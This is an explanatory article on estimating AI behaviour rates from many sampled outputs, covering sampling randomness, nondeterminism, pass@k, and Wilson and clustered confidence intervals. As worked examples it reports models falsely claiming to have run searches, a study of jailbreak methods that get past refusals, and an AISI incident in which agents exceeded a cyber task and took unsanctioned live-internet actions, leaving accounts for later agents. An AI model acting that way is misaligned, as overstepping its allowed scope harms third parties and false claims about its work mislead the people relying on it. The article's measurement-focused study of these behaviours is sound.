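# Measuring AI Behaviour by Rates over Many Outputs: Sampling, Confidence Intervals and Reporting

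## Why does one answer say little about how a model behaves?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies build products such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test how the models behave, for example whether they invent sources or claim to have done work they never did. The same model can give different answers to the same question. A *transcript* is the record of one conversation, or of one run by an agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser). It therefore shows only one of many texts the model could have produced.

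To measure how often a model does something, evaluators draw many outputs and count those that meet a written definition, such as "claims to have run a search it did not run". The outputs that meet the definition form a *behaviour class*, and their share of all the outputs is the *behaviour rate*. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that evaluators often instead treat a model as a fixed function, like a calculator, even though chance enters at several points.

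### How a model produces text

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call the random draw *sampling* and one complete output a *sample*.

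*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the probabilities at one such step. The token "know" had 49.75%, "have" 43.91% and "need" 3.18%, and all other tokens shared the small remainder. A random draw from that list gives "know" about half the time. The model then computes its next probabilities from text that includes the drawn token, so an answer that continued with "know" and one that continued with "have" can differ in content a few hundred tokens later.

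A setting called *temperature* controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting it:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. If the figures above are for T = 1, then at T = 0.5 "know" rises to 56%, "have" stays near 44%, and "need" drops from 3% to about 0.2%. Lowering the temperature suppresses unlikely tokens first and affects a close runner-up much less. Even at T = 0.1, "have" would still come up about 22% of the time. At T = 0 the formula is undefined, and by convention the software takes the most probable token at every step, which is called *greedy decoding*. The term "temperature" comes from physics. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains that a cold system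 tends to stay in its lowest-energy state, much as a model at low temperature tends to stay with its most probable token.

Outside testers cannot always change this setting. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a default of 1.0 and a range from 0 to 1 for one of its interfaces. But a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejects every temperature except 1, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Anyone who tests such a model from outside cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness, so they have to sample repeatedly.

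### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

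This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token, and the software on the graphics chips (GPUs) sets their order based on the size of the job. Providers process requests from many users together in a *batch*, whose size varies with traffic. The order of the additions varies with it, so the last digits of one user's scores can depend on how many other people are using the service.

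Researchers disagree about why the order of operations changes. Yuan and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines rejects this for ordinary text generation, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical results each time when repeated 1,000 times on a GPU. It attributes the changes to varying batch size instead. The evidence favours this explanation. When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, although a separate test load took 42 seconds instead of 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) also found no change when a small model processed each text twice on its own, but processing the texts in batches of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps.

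All 62 changes occurred at steps where the two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other on the model's scoring scale, and only 4.3% of steps were that close. In the example of such a change from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by about six percentage points in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Changes at only 0.19% of steps can affect many answers because answers are long. If changes fell independently at that rate, a 300-token answer would contain at least one about 43% of the time, and everything after it would build on a different word. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching altered 53.8% of answers somewhere, which a training remedy reduced to 38.1%. They also found that the variation disappeared at one text length for every batch size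 they tried, but returned at a slightly shorter length. A tester who tested only the first length would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

A model's wording can change without its behaviour changing. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and almost any sensible definition of a behaviour would put the two answers in the same class. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) therefore keeps measurements of changed text separate from measurements of changed task results. Swapping one software component altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts, but this figure doesn't measure whether the task results changed.

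A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, includes two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero in which 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve when it used low-precision numbers, but the variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

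Small differences between runs can grow more when a model works as an agent, because each action changes what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten runs per task for each setup. At temperature zero, one model solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

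Their data give a second reason not to rely on temperature zero. One model solved 31.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to get consistent results may therefore be measuring behaviour that users at the normal setting never see. The rounding problem also persists at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9, so it adds a little to the ordinary randomness of sampling.

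### Why this output, and how often?

Explaining why a model gave a strange answer is different from knowing how often it gives answers of that kind. The Feynman test is a rare case where there is a decent account of both. Some answers had "New York City" because two continuations were nearly tied at the 103rd token, and a shift in server load changed the batch size, which altered the rounding enough to change which one was picked. This happened in 8 of 1,000 answers. Nobody could have worked out that rate from the explanation, or discovered the role of batch size from the count alone. Estimating how often a model gives a certain kind of answer requires drawing more outputs.

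### A behaviour that occurs 2% of the time

Suppose that in 2% of its answers, a model falsely claims to have run a search. A tester who draws only one answer has a 2% chance of seeing the false claim. The other 98% of the time, the answer looks fine and the tester learns almost nothing about whether the problem exists.

If each independent sample has a 0.98 chance of missing the behaviour, the chance that all n samples miss it is 0.98ⁿ.

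| Samples drawn | Chance that none shows the behaviour | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 150 | 5% | 95% |

If a model shows a behaviour in one answer out of fifty on average, about two in three testers who sample twenty answers will not see it, and most people would conclude from that result that the model doesn't behave this way. Even with 150 answers each, about one tester in twenty would not see it.

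For the same reason, one bad transcript is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a behaviour with a 2% rate appears in about 20,000 of them, and one with a rate of one in 100,000 still appears in about ten. A screenshot of any of these can be widely shared, and people who see it can't tell which rate produced it, only that the rate is above zero. A bad answer drawn at random would be a little more informative, since it is thirty times as likely to come up with a model that misbehaves 60% of the time as with one that misbehaves 2% of the time, but people rarely choose at random which transcripts to share.

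The assumption of independence matters because a 2% rate could also mean that one prompt in fifty triggers the behaviour every time and the other forty-nine never do. The chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in a single sample is its *elicitation probability*, which in this case is either 0 or 1. A tester who sent the same prompt 150 times would see the behaviour 150 times or not at all. Real tests fall between this extreme and the one where every prompt has the same probability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated agent tasks five times each and found that most tasks hardly varied between repeats, while a minority varied a great deal. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of those every time. One run per task could not have identified those 12.

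### From samples to an estimate

In statistics, the *population* is everything a claim is about, which here means all the answers the model would give to the relevant prompts under the stated settings. Nobody can collect them all, so the evaluator samples some and uses the share that shows the behaviour as an *estimate* of the rate in the population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends treating test questions the same way, as a sample from an unseen "question universe", with the average over that universe as the quantity of interest. Chance then affects the estimate through both the questions that happened to be in the test and the answers the model happened to give to them.

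An estimate from a limited number of samples will usually differ from the true rate, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. For the 2% behaviour and 150 independent samples, it is about 1.1 percentage points. On average, three of the 150 answers will show the behaviour, but if many evaluators ran the same test, about 87% of them would count between one and five. Those evaluators would report rates from 0.7% to 3.3% for the same model, without any of them having made a mistake. More samples shrink the standard error but don't reduce errors that push every estimate in the same direction, such as a faulty definition or a test full of unusual prompts.

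A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty in an estimated rate as a range. An evaluator who found a behaviour in three of 150 outputs could report an estimate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 5.7%, using one of several standard methods. The 95% describes the method. If evaluators used it in many valid studies, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

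The true rate is a fixed number, so the 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 5.7% either contains it or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common mistakes, including the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. To attach a probability to one specific interval, an analyst must also assume which rates were plausible before the test, and the result is then called a *credible interval*.

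Another mistake on their list is to expect 95% of future estimates to fall inside the interval. Even under ideal conditions, with two equally precise studies of the same quantity, the first study's interval contains the second study's estimate only about 83% of the time, because both estimates are off by some amount. So a second evaluator whose result falls outside the first interval has not necessarily found a change in the model. The interval also doesn't rule out values outside it. A true rate of 6% would make three cases in 150 somewhat unlikely, but it could still produce them.

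Greenland and colleagues add that the 95% figure is correct only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including assumptions about how the analyst chose what to publish. Suppose an evaluator ran the 150-sample test five times on the 2% model and published only the run with the most false claims. The evaluator would still report a 95% interval, calculated as above, but it would miss the true rate about 15% of the time.

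## What is being counted when a behaviour is given a rate?

A behaviour rate averages over both the prompts that arrive and the answers the model draws for them. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of a prompt x, a term that Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An evaluator can estimate it by sending x many times and counting. The behaviour rate R is the average of these probabilities over the *prompt distribution*, which is the range of inputs from which test prompts come, with the frequency of each kind:

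R = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here w(x) is the share of all prompts that are x, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives three kinds of prompt and sometimes falsely claims to have run a search.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Elicitation probability | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an order | 70% | 0% | 0 points |
| Questions about refund rules | 25% | 2% | 0.5 points |
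| Requests to look up current prices | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| All prompts | 100% | | 2% |

The rate is 2%, and three quarters of the false claims come from one twentieth of the prompts.

Other authors use similar words for different quantities. Jones and colleagues define "behavior frequency" as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the shop's assistant would have a behavior frequency of 5%. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour, which is about 87% for 100 random prompts to this assistant. All of these figures are correct for the same model, so a reader can learn very little from a percentage without its definition.

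### One model, many rates

The evaluator first has to write down what counts as the behaviour. If the model ran no search, "I searched and found three shops" is clearly a false claim. "Prices currently start at £40" only hints at a search, and a definition that includes such hints will give a higher rate from the same outputs. A definition can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of defining undesirable output as any text that contains the word "hibiscus".

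Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a real case, in which an earlier study reported that attempts to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 break OpenAI's rules on political activity succeeded more than 80% of the time. They read the study's ten test prompts for that category and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was plainly allowed for two. Many of the reported successes may therefore have been answers that the rules permitted.

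The rate depends on the mix of prompts as much as on how the behaviour is defined. If price requests to the shop's assistant rose from 5% to 20% of prompts, and order questions fell to 55%, the rate would rise from 2% to 6.5% without any change in the model.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that agents have a fixed prompt distribution. Classical reliability engineering calculates a failure rate over a known range of demands, but an agent can encounter any web page, tool or instruction. This is a good objection to any claim to have found *the* failure rate of an agent. An evaluator can still choose a distribution, describe it and report the rate for it, but needs separate evidence to show whether it resembles real use.

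Elicitation probabilities change with settings, such as temperature, and with tools, such as the computer an agent works on. Anthropic describes a programming task in which some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the machine runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution, and the attempt fails.

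Finally, the evaluator has to choose a unit: a turn (one reply), a conversation, an agent run or a user. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its turns and every conversation has ten turns. If the bad turns occur independently, about 40% of conversations contain at least one. If every turn is bad in the conversations that contain any, only 5% do, and if no conversation has more than one, 50% do. The evaluator therefore needs to know how bad turns cluster to convert a rate per turn into a rate per conversation, and how bad conversations cluster to convert that into a rate per user.

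### Equal averages

Consider two models that both have a behaviour rate of 5%. One misbehaves 5% of the time on every prompt, while the other always misbehaves on one prompt in twenty and never on the rest. If an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and takes one sample for each, every sample has a 5% chance of showing the behaviour with either model. The number of bad outputs therefore follows the same distribution for both, and the evaluator cannot use it to tell them apart. The evaluator might guess which model it was if the failing prompts had something obvious in common, but would still not know whether the same prompts would fail again.

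Sampling each prompt five times shows the difference. Both models produce about 25 bad outputs in 500. The scattered model's bad outputs come from about 23 prompts, mostly one each, while the concentrated model's all come from about five prompts that fail every time.

The mathematics separates the two patterns in the same way. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the total variance splits into two parts:

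R(1 − R) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The left side is 0.0475 for both models. The first term on the right is the variation between repeats of the same prompt, and the second is the variation between prompts. For the scattered model the first term is 0.0475 and the second is zero, and for the concentrated model it is the other way round. Taking one sample per prompt lets us estimate only the total.

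Real tests show the same thing in milder form. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same table question than on repeats of the same logic question, but their results varied more across table questions than across logic questions. The researchers separated the two kinds of variation with mixed models, a statistical method that estimates both at once.

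The pattern affects what people can do about a problem. A developer can look for what the concentrated model's bad prompts have in common, then block those prompts or retrain the model on them, but a user who gets a bad answer gains nothing by asking again. The scattered model has no such group of prompts to fix, but a user who asks again will usually get a good answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument about agents: a company can plan around failures that fall on a fixed set of tasks, but not around failures that fall on different tasks each time.

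### Success once, or success every time

Evaluators who repeat each task often report one of two other measures. *Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and *pass^k* is the chance of success in all k. For a task with success probability p and independent tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator then averages the results over tasks. Both measures equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, and they diverge as k grows. The size of the gap depends on how the success rate varies across tasks, as two agents with a 60% success rate illustrate.

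| Agent | Average success | At least one success in 5 tries | Success in all 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can try repeatedly and recognise a success. A programmer with automatic tests can discard four broken programs and keep the fifth. An attacker who wants forbidden instructions also needs only one answer that works. Pass^k suits a customer-service agent, because each customer gets one try and the company needs every try to go well.

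An evaluator with more than k tries per task can use all of them. The guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the usual estimate of pass@k from n tries with c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k tries that can be picked from n, so the formula gives the share of those groups that contain at least one success. With three successes in ten tries and k = 5, 21 of the 252 groups contain no success, so the estimate is 92%.

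Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that pass@k makes weak agents look good. A 5% chance of success per try becomes a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 tries and a 99.4% chance in 100. His objection is sound wherever a wrong answer has consequences or is hard to recognise, which covers most work that people hand to agents. It is weaker for security tests, because attackers do retry.

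Comparing success rates can mislead when they use different values of k, the number of outputs sampled per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of two methods for getting past a model's refusals. The study reported success on 89% of harmful requests with its own method and 31% with a rival method, but it counted its own method as successful if any of 392 outputs worked, and sampled only one output per request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of working per output has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 outputs.

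Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the same family of models, which is now old. Raising the temperature left the average success per output near 20% over most of the range, but it changed the chances of success for individual requests. Many fell, while more requests went from almost no chance to a small one. The "at least once" figure therefore rose, although a single attempt was on average no more likely to work than before.

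### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured repeated behaviour on a larger scale. The version of the study that Princeton described to NIST in March 2026 covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, and the later conference version covers 15 models. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

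The study has twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness measures how well an agent handles tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success. Safety measures how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm follows. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

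Their measure of outcome consistency starts from the share of successes on each task, p̂:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. With unlimited repeats, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task would score 0.04, while one that always succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 1. Five repeats make this difference somewhat less clear. An agent whose success is a coin flip would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to none. The measure also separates agents poorly when the behaviour is rare. With unlimited repeats, an agent that shows the behaviour 5% of the time on every task would score 0.81, and one that always shows it on a fixed 5% of tasks and never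 on the rest would score 1.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including the newest. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little. Newer models did break fewer rules and judge their own average success more accurately.

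The study covers only two tests, with one set of supporting software for each, so its figures may not apply to other kinds of work. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using temperature zero probably makes agents look more consistent than they would be at normal settings. That bias makes the low consistency scores more convincing.

### These questions, or all questions like them

A test gives results only for the prompts it contains, but readers usually want to know about similar prompts that could have been included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A behaviour rate can likewise describe either the prompts tested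 or all potential prompts similar to them.

An evaluator will often calculate nearly the same estimate for a fixed set of questions and for the wider population, but the uncertainty differs. Randomness in the model's answers affects both estimates, while the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate for the wider population.

The two 5% models show how large the difference can be. With five samples from each of 100 random prompts, the scattered model's standard error is about 1.0 percentage point for either quantity, because every prompt has the same rate. For the concentrated model, the standard error on the fixed set is zero, because each prompt always gives the same result and the evaluator learns the exact rate for those 100 prompts. But the standard error for the wider population is about 2.2 points, because the set might contain three of the bad prompts or eight. Repeating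 the same 100 prompts a thousand times would not reduce it.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three popular question sets. According to NIST, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then say that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on others of the same kind.

The fixed set is the right target when only its questions matter, for example when a developer checks that an update has not broken 200 required answers. A claim that a model "invents sources 5% of the time" is about the wider population, so it needs the larger uncertainty estimate.

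### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

An incident in July 2026 produced several counts that are easy to mistake for rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hard cyber security challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents went beyond the task and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

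Per run, the share is 10 of 122, or 8%. But AISI tested seven models and did not run them equally often. The share was 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. No model had a rate of 8%, and weighting the seven models equally gives an average of about 3%. The 8% therefore depends partly on how many runs AISI gave each model.

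Nineteen actions in 122 runs is a rate of 16 actions per hundred runs, not the percentage of runs in which an action occurred. The rate also depends on how investigators divide one long effort into separate actions. AISI reports that most of the 19 came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Ten runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than ten cases that arose separately.

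None of these figures measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The agents all faced the same kind of hard cyber task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off filters that the developers normally apply. The unit was a long autonomous run, which has little in common with a typical conversation. To estimate a rate for customers, an evaluator would need to run the models as the developers release them, on tasks drawn from what customers ask for. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

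## How is a confidence interval worked out, and when does the usual formula fail?

The usual formula for a confidence interval uses only the number of samples and the number of *hits* (outputs in the behaviour class). It works well for common behaviours in large tests. It fails when hits are few or when samples depend on one another, and tests of AI behaviour often have both problems.

### The standard error of an average

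*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual method for language models. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently from a much larger population and takes one sample for each. Let s(i) be the score of sample i, s̄ the average of the scores, and Var(s) the variance of a single score, or its average squared distance from the true mean.

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of n × Var(s). Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n². That leaves Var(s)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

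SE = √( Var(s) / n )

The evaluator doesn't know Var(s), but can estimate it from the scores:

Var(s) ≈ Σ (s(i) − s̄)² / (n − 1)

The divisor is n − 1 because the scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean.

For a behaviour rate, each score is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the share of hits. The hits lie 1 − s̄ from the average and the other samples lie s̄ from it, so the average squared distance is s̄(1 − s̄)² + (1 − s̄)s̄², which simplifies to s̄(1 − s̄). The standard error becomes:

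SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

This short form works only for yes/no scores. If a grader can award half marks, scores lie closer together, so the short form gives too large a standard error. Miller found this mistake in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models.

The step from a standard error to an interval relies on the *central limit theorem*. It states that the average of many independent scores follows an approximately normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true mean, whatever the individual scores look like. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, which gives:

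95% interval = s̄ ± 1.96 × SE

### Three hits in fifty samples

Suppose three of 50 independent samples are hits. Then s̄ is 6%, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50), or 3.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. The values from −0.6% to zero are impossible, because a rate can't be negative and the three hits show that it isn't zero.

Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't fix the upper end, which can be too low. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find too few hits gives an interval that is too narrow as well as a rate that is too low. If the true rate is 6%, a test of 50 samples finds no hits or just one about 19% of the time, and the whole interval then lies below 6%. In rare cases the whole interval lies above 6%. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 81% of the time.

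The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, fixes this by calculating the standard error differently. For every possible true rate θ, it uses the standard error that the test would have if θ were correct. It keeps θ if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|s̄ − θ| ≤ z √( θ(1 − θ) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

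[ s̄ + z²/(2n) ± z √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For three hits in 50, the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2%. Each end is a true rate that lies 1.96 standard errors from the observed 6%, using the standard error at that true rate. The standard error is 2.0 points at 2.1% and 5.2 points at 16.2%. If the true rate is 6%, about 97% of Wilson intervals from 50 samples contain it. The interval of 0.7% to 5.7% given earlier for three hits in 150 is also a Wilson interval.

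A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution is a standard curve called Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses), which here is Beta(4, 48). The middle 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 hits in 50 |
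|---|---|
| Usual formula | −0.6% to 12.6% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 2.2% to 16.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% |

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates the interval from the exact probability of each count. It guarantees that *coverage*, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is at least 95% whatever that rate is. As a result, the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

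### How far the usual interval falls short

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true rate. They picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and ran all of this five times. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. It did so less often on smaller tests, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at all four sizes.

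Bowyer and colleagues call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for the 100-question tests, where the interval misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, averaged over all true rates. The interval does worse for uncommon behaviours, and the misbehaviour that evaluators look for is usually uncommon. If a behaviour has a true rate of 2%, the usual interval from 100 samples covers that rate only about 87% of the time.

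The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same flat distribution that the method takes as its prior. The Wilson interval also did well, without this advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's. They recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and both take one or two lines of code.

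Bowyer and colleagues criticise Miller in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, but they agree with him that every score should come with its uncertainty and that the usual formula is acceptable for tests with thousands of independent questions. Miller justifies the formula for "a large number of questions", but his worked example also applies it to a coding test with 164. Bowyer and colleagues reply that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that many specialised tests have only tens. They also point out that the alternatives are no worse in large tests, so an evaluator loses nothing by always using them.

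How much the choice of formula matters depends on the score. For 83.6% on 164 questions, the usual formula gives 77.9% to 89.3% and Wilson gives 77.2% to 88.5%, a difference that would rarely change a conclusion. For rare behaviours, the number of hits matters more than the number of samples. The usual formula gives a negative lower limit for one, two or three hits in any test of 14 or more samples, even one with 100,000. "A few hundred datapoints" is therefore not a safe threshold for rare misbehaviour, and Wilson is the better default for a single behaviour rate.

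Even a good method is of little use when the sample is too small. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 data points.

### Samples that share a source

All of these intervals assume independent samples. In many tests, though, several questions are about the same passage, or several prompts are variations on one scenario. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of those questions wrong. Statisticians call this dependence *clustering*, and each group that shares a source is a cluster.

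Suppose the 50 samples came from ten documents, with five questions about each, and all three hits came from the same document. The three hits are then weaker evidence about documents in general than three hits from three different documents. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which the social sciences have long used:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different samples i and j in the same cluster. For each pair, we multiply the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive when both scores are on the same side of the average, which increases the standard error, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which reduces it. When scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error.

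The clustered standard error is 5.7 percentage points if all three hits are in one document and 2.9 if they are in three different documents. The ordinary formula gives 3.4 in both cases.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is roughly how many independent questions would have given the same precision.

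| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. An evaluator also can't work out the correction from cluster sizes alone. If a model always got a problem right in all ten languages or wrong in all ten, the ratio for MGSM would be √10, or 3.16, so the actual ratio of 1.88 means that the model often gets a problem right in some languages and wrong in others.

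The clustered formula needs many clusters. Ten documents provide only ten independent observations of how documents differ, however many questions the evaluator asks about each one. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did, though the data were again simulated from the model that the method assumes.

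The formula also requires the clusters to be independent of one another, which the runs in the AISI incident were not.

### Repeats of one prompt are a cluster too

When an evaluator sends each of n prompts K times, Miller advises averaging the repeats for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the n averages. The usual formula fails if n × K is used as the number of samples, because repeats of one prompt share that prompt's elicitation probability.

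The variance from the previous section has two parts, W + B = R(1 − R), where W is the average variance between repeats of the same prompt and B is the variance between prompts.

| Calculation | Squared standard error |
|---|---|
| Pooling all n × K samples | (W + B) / (nK) |
| Correct for new prompts of the same kind | W / (nK) + B / n |
| Correct for these n prompts only | W / (nK) |

Pooling divides B by nK, as if every repeat had used a new prompt. An evaluator might send 100 random prompts, five times each, to the concentrated model, which always misbehaves on one prompt in twenty, and find a rate of exactly 5%. Pooling would give an interval of about 3.1% to 6.9%, but the correct interval for new prompts is roughly 0.7% to 9.3%. With a thousand repeats of each prompt, the pooled interval would shrink to between 4.9% and 5.1%, while the correct one would stay the same.

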